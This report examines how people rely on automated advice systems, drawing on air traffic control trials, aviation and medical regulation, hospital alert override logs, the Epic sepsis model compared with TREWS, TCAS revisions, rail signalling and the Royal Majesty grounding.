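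To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by the programs. The instructors agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.59 between their scores (1 would be perfect agreement), but they agreed about as well on the programs as on the trainees.

In January 2025, Hawk failed all four skills and Falcon passed only coordination. Hawk's developers used the written comments to make it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft sooner. In August, Hawk passed every skill except safety, even though it had never let two aircraft get too close.

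The instructors failed Hawk because they teach controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or the controller says nothing more. They found one unsafe instruction and six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation. Hawk would have received full marks on a test that only counted losses of separation. Controllers would have had a good professional reason to refuse to work with Hawk, and its developers learned of that reason before asking anyone to rely on it.

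Passing the course would not show that controllers accept a program, because nobody has to work with it during the examination. Carvell and colleagues also left out radio communication and the skills the course calls human factors, such as a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes. The examination would fit best before a human-in-the-loop simulation, where it could reject programs that controllers should not have to supervise.

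### What regulators ask for

Regulators increasingly want evidence about how people use automation, but they rarely say how much appropriate reliance is enough.

In 2020, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised NUREG-0700, its general guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces in nuclear plants. Its 2012 review model, NUREG-0711, calls for tests in which operating crews handle realistic events in a simulator and evaluators judge the results against criteria set in advance. This method suits adaptive systems well, but O'Hara and Higgins found relatively few guidelines on features specific to adaptive automation, such as how to divide tasks between the operator and the software. Their 2020 review is research for the regulator to consider and does not bind applicants.

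European aviation rules for artificial intelligence are not yet final. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third version of its technical guidance, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The second version, from March 2024, covers software that assists people or works alongside them.

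In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests asking applicants how they have dealt with alerts, explanations, overrides and training, and whether people can realistically play their expected role when things go wrong. It also calls for validation under abnormal and extreme conditions, and for more evidence where people rely more heavily on the output. An applicant who says that controllers will check every recommendation should therefore have to show that they can, preferably by testing whether they catch errors planted in a simulator.

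The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some clinical software as a medical device and exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version published three weeks earlier, sets out four conditions for exemption. One is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. An alert like Copenhagen's would therefore not be exempt.

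The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data they used, how well it performed in clinical studies and what information is missing for the patient in question. It adds that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. This is a weak demand for evidence, because clinicians can see the basis for a recommendation and still not notice that the recommendation is wrong, as happened in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Developers could test their explanations by giving clinicians a mixture of good and bad recommendations and counting how many of each they accept.

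## Watching the system in service

A trial lasts weeks or months, and its users know that evaluators are watching. After release, new staff arrive, users form habits and cases come up that nobody tested. A system that passed its trial can still become a nuisance or a danger, so the organisation running it needs a log of what the system did, how users responded and what happened next.

Electronic health records store alerts alongside prescriptions, test results and outcomes, so hospitals have the most complete logs, but they do not always learn much from them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that administrators counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed, whether or not clinicians accepted it or patients benefited. Staff hesitated to add new alerts but rarely changed or retired old ones.

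### What to record

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert, and who saw it | Which users carry the load | A falling total may mean that the software is missing more |
| Overrides, with reasons | Which alerts users dispute | Users may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest |
| Response times | Answers too quick for anyone to have read the alert | A quick answer may come from someone who already knew |
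| Features switched off | Which functions cost users more than they help | Some users leave everything on out of inertia |
| Workarounds | Needs that the design does not meet | Many happen where the system keeps no log |
| The user's next action, and the outcome | Whether the alert changed anything | The action may remove the problem before anyone can confirm it |

The reasons users give for overriding warnings need to be checked against what they did next. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 warnings about potentially harmful drug combinations at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 92.2% of them. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of overrides, physicians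 said they would follow the advice in some form while keeping the prescription. The hospital could check whether they did by looking for a blood test or a new dose over the next few days. If neither appears, the physician may have chosen the reason just to close the window quickly.

Some overrides only postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most often because they planned to measure the pressure again, which is a sensible response to a single high reading. Other overrides reflect bad timing. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines that appeared if the physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part.

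Workarounds can also point to a fault elsewhere. Many hospitals keep medicines in automated cabinets, which nurses can override to take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025) links frequent overrides to queues, late prescriptions and confusion about when overrides are allowed. Reprimanding nurses for using the override would not shorten the queues.

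### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The ranges are wide partly because the studies covered different kinds of alerts. For drug interaction alerts alone, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%.

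More recent figures vary almost as much. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. Inpatient prescribing produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered, so nobody could have considered each one carefully.

At the other extreme, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of them, and the rate changed little between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% of the warnings (845 of 1,412) when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% (37 of 949) for everyone else. They probably took earlier use as evidence that the drug was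 safe for that patient. Judging whether they were right would take medical evidence that isn't in the log, but the log does show which overrides to examine.

A hospital-wide average can also combine alerts that work in quite different ways. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts, which left prescribers little choice, stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The combined rate of 33% does not describe any of the three types.

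### Reviewing a sample of overrides

A high override rate has at least three possible explanations: the alerts are wrong, the alerts are right but tell users nothing new, or users have stopped reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit and cause clinicians to miss true alerts. Somebody has to read the patients' records to find out which explanation applies.

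*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviews 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department and how physicians responded to them. The alerts appeared as text on the prescribing screen, and physicians did not have to answer them. Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that physicians often ignored. For each kind, they sampled both overrides and prescription changes from the log. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then judged whether the alert and the response were appropriate.

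| | Right response | Wrong response | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert (28) | 13 physicians heeded it | 15 overrode it | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert (354) | 340 overrode it | 8 heeded it | 6 |

Bad alerts caused most of these overrides, since 340 of the 355 (96%) were justified. The software applied general dosing rules and did not account for the patient's condition.

Physicians overrode 54% of the relevant alerts and 96% of the irrelevant ones. Had they stopped looking, the two rates would have been equal, so they were still telling the alerts apart to some extent. But they also missed more than half of the alerts that mattered, which is not visible in the overall override rate of 93%.

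The third explanation is harder to test with this review, because Park and colleagues counted an alert as relevant only if it had also helped the physician to prescribe. An accurate warning about something the physician had already dealt with would count as irrelevant. This definition may also exaggerate how well physicians distinguished good alerts from bad ones. The reviewers agreed only moderately about the alerts (0.47) and less about the responses (0.28), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

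A hospital reviewing overridden alerts should ask separately whether the alert was correct, whether the clinician had already dealt with the problem, and whether the final decision suited the patient. Suppose reviewers of 100 overrides find 70 incorrect alerts, 20 correct alerts about problems already being handled, and ten correct alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed. The hospital should then fix the rule that produced the incorrect alerts, suppress alerts when the record shows that someone has acted, and check whether the ten wrong dismissals harmed patients. It cannot set these priorities from the override rate alone, because the rate would be the same if 70 alerts had been wrongly dismissed and only ten had been incorrect.

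The records also showed that the log was unreliable. Physicians often removed a prescription after an alert and then entered the same one again within 48 hours, which Park and colleagues counted as an override. This happened in at least 155 of the 182 cases the log recorded as changes. An earlier study of the same department relied on the log and reported an override rate of 61.9%. The choice of frequently ignored alerts explains some of the difference between the two rates, but a hospital that counts only a physician's first response to an alert will overestimate acceptance.

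Random samples are good for estimating how common a problem is but may miss rare, serious ones. If reviewers found no harmful override in a random sample of 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Across the roughly 4.2 million overrides at the two Saudi hospitals, that would be about 50,000 cases. Reviewers therefore also need a targeted sample, for example of patients who later came to harm or of clinicians who override unusually often.

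*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) took the second approach, examining 496 overrides by the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often. Even in this group, reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), reviewers knew they might be assessing frequent overriders but did not know any clinician's override rate, a useful precaution against judging them too harshly.

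### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Software that monitors every patient's record is therefore a natural way to look for it. Two such systems have had very different receptions.

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, cite an early evaluation in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases. In that evaluation, about 2% of its alerts came within the 24 hours before a case began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical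 Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that the model's performance in other evaluations ranged from worse than chance to good.

One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which clinicians often order because they already suspect an infection. An alert based on that input can be correct but give them no new information. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 53% when researchers counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe also reports, citing other work, that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. If so, many of them may have been ignoring alerts about infections they already suspected.

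In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They measured how often each version gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, where 50% is chance. The new version did so 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the site, and the old one 65% to 84%. The new version did nearly as well when they counted only the scores given before clinicians first acted on a possible infection.

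Users would still see mostly false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts but could not make the remaining ones more accurate. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

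According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first. The organisations still using the first version had a clear reason to switch, though Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and did not test whether clinicians acted on its alerts or whether patients lived longer.

### How TREWS compares

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which flags possible sepsis and prompts a clinician to record whether they agree. Henry and colleagues studied its use at five hospitals from 2018 to 2020. In the closest available comparison, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, keeping its scores hidden from clinicians. At one of the thresholds examined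 in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model caught the same share of cases as TREWS.

| | Epic, second version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 82% | 82% |
| Other visits flagged | 19% | 5% |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 11% | 25% |
| Clinicians' response | Not tested | Assessment entered for 89% of flagged visits |

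The last two TREWS percentages for flagged visits can be calculated from Henry and colleagues' counts. TREWS appears to have raised far fewer false alerts per case caught, but the hospitals, patients and definitions of sepsis all differed. When Dutta and colleagues applied the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, that change alone reduced the share of Epic's flagged visits with sepsis from 11.4% to 6.8%.

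Clinicians responded to TREWS unusually often. Henry and colleagues put the usual response to such tools at 6% to 45% of alerts. Clinicians also exercised judgement rather than simply clicking "yes". They confirmed about 71% of the alerts they assessed for patients who had sepsis by the researchers' later definition, and about 25% of those for patients who did not.

Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms, which is when an alert is most useful. They also dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night. Clinicians who had recently used the system were 22% more likely to respond within three hours, but clinicians were less likely to respond when there had been many alerts over the previous day.

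### Why clinicians may have preferred TREWS

TREWS raised few alerts, showed the reasons for each, and put the alerts in the record where clinicians were already working. At one hospital, it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which reports interviews with 20 TREWS users. Mirugwe gives most credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design TREWS, but notes that the two systems also differed in their training data, definitions, settings and institutional support. No study has varied these one at a time, so how much each one contributed is a matter of judgement. The pFAST tool for air traffic controllers also had its users' help but still failed, which suggests that involving users is not enough if the tool is inaccurate.

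The evidence that TREWS saves lives is weaker than it may sound. Healthcare Dive reports that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital if a clinician acted on the alert in time. The study behind this figure did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS. It compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts they did not confirm in that time. Obvious sepsis is easier to confirm and perhaps easier to treat, and an attentive doctor on a quiet shift may both answer alerts and give better care. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the record, but the record usually does not show how attentive a doctor was.

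A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes one in Thailand that tested a machine-learning alert other than TREWS. With the alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment, but not that TREWS reduces deaths.

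Live alerts can also distort the evidence used to judge them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. A false alert might prompt clinicians to do both, making it more likely that the alert would be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model went into use, so a large distortion is unlikely.

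TREWS is now a commercial product of Bayesian Health, whose founder, Suchi Saria, co-wrote Henry and colleagues' paper. The FDA cleared TREWS on 30 April 2026 as "substantially equivalent", meaning about as safe and effective as a device already on the market (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Medical Device Network reports that the company obtained clearance based on the observational study of deaths.

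When Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced a wider rollout of the software, it reported a tenfold fall in false alerts and a 46% rise in identified cases. These results from ordinary use are promising, but the clinic has invested in the company, according to Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*. An independent count of alerts, responses and deaths before and after the rollout would be more convincing.

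### TCAS: revising a system that pilots distrusted

Airline pilots had a similar problem with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). According to *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, pilots often disregarded early versions because they seemed to raise too many false alarms, even though the pilots had been trained to expect some and investigate them.

Many of these alarms occurred because TCAS has no information about the instructions pilots receive. It projects the paths of two aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. If one is climbing quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below the other, the projection shows a collision, although the pilot is about to level off as instructed. Pilots who ignored such an alarm were usually right about the traffic, but the habit was dangerous because a real emergency could begin in exactly the same way.

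American regulators collected reports from pilots and controllers and had the software revised. A version released in 1993 reduced nuisance alerts at low altitude. Another, approved in 1997, withheld instructions when the aircraft would pass far enough apart horizontally. A third revision, in 2008, replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off" because some pilots in service had responded to the original wording by manoeuvring the wrong way.

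In making the revisions, engineers treated pilots' behaviour as evidence of a design problem that more training alone would not have fixed. But reducing nuisance alerts can lead to missed warnings, as the 2025 collision near Washington showed. Engineers therefore have to study the encounters in which the software gave no alert as well as those in which pilots complained.

### Rail signallers and partial use

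Many systems let users accept some of the automation's work and replace the rest, so a record of whether the automation is on or off will not show how much of its work they accept. British rail signallers, for example, use Automatic Route Setting, software that sets each train's route according to the timetable and decides which late trains should go first. Signallers can turn it off, block it from one stretch of track, or set a route before it does.

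Researchers watched 21 experienced signallers at four centres over 24 sessions of 90 minutes, noting what they were doing every five seconds. All but one signaller chose to use the software, so by that measure nearly everyone accepted it. But signallers spent from 1% to 19% of their time intervening, even at workstations with almost identical traffic. Their overall trust, measured by questionnaire, was neutral. They agreed that the software worked well on normal days and said it worked badly during disruption, so it was reasonable to leave it on and step in when necessary.

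Signallers who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted the software and understood how and why it made decisions. Answers to most questions about its reliability and competence showed no such difference. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability in real workplaces. But all the signallers used the same software, so its reliability varied little between them and could hardly explain why they behaved differently. A less reliable version might have changed everyone's behaviour.

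The link between intervention and understanding is also tentative, because the comparison of people who intervened often with those who intervened less involved only 13 people. Signallers who understand the software may see less need to step in, or those who step in often may have seen it make more puzzling decisions. Frequent intervention may even show skill, if it prevents delays that the software would have caused. One signaller intervened much more in one session than in another at the same workstation, though trains ran smoothly both times. Managers should therefore not label a signaller distrustful based on one shift's log.

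### The Royal Majesty: acceptance that outlives reliability

A low override rate can be more dangerous than a high one because nobody complains. In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, while its officers were still relying on a position display that had lost its satellite signal. Nobody was hurt, but the accident caused $2 million in damage and cost the company $5 million in lost revenue. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* quotes the investigators' finding that the officers were "sailing the map display instead of using navigation aids or lookout information". The investigators also blamed the company for not training the officers properly in what the automation could and could not do.

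A log of the officers' behaviour would have looked excellent, because they consulted the display regularly and followed it, as they had on earlier voyages when it was right. Only a comparison with another source would have revealed the failure. The ship carried a separate radio navigation receiver, and software could have continuously compared the position it gave with the displayed one and raised an alarm when the two drifted apart.

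The same principle applies to advice. Hospitals usually review overrides, but they also need to review a sample of accepted advice, because that is where undetected errors collect. Let *A* be the share of advice that users accept and *q* the share that is correct. If *A* is greater than *q*, users must be accepting some wrong advice, and the amount is at least

*A* − *q*.

Suppose that a system's advice is right 95% of the time and users accept 94% of it. After a change in the patients or the software, the advice is right only 80% of the time, but users still accept 94%. Of every 100 pieces of advice, 20 are now wrong and users reject only six in total, so they accept at least 14 wrong ones. Someone monitoring only the acceptance rate would miss the problem, because that rate hasn't changed.

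Other signs of over-reliance appear earlier. Users may start responding too quickly to have read the advice, or stop opening the explanation. They may accept advice just as often when the system's confidence is low, as the Swedish dispatchers did. None of these signs proves over-reliance, since an expert can recognise a familiar case at a glance. Each is a reason to examine a sample of accepted advice and to test in a simulator whether users still catch planted errors.

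### When to narrow or withdraw a system

Narrowing a system makes sense if its errors are concentrated in cases that software can identify. At Mass General Brigham, for example, the second version of Epic's model scored 90% in the emergency department, 82% on the wards and 76% in intensive care at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis within eight hours, on the same scale where 50% is chance. A hospital could show alerts in the emergency department and run the model silently in intensive care until it improved. Intensive care patients would lose any correct warnings, but their nurses already watch them closely.

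Withdrawing the system is better if its errors are serious and users cannot recognise them in time, or if reviews keep finding that it does not improve decisions. A system should also stop giving advice immediately when it loses data it depends on. The organisation should set these limits before release and name someone with the authority to act on them. Otherwise the decision will fall to people who have already paid for the system and users who have grown used to it.

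Users who trust a failing system will probably object to losing it, and some may no longer be ready to work without it. Before a planned withdrawal, they need time to practise the task by hand and enough staff to cover the extra work. They also need to know exactly when the alerts will stop, or they may take the silence to mean that every patient is safe.
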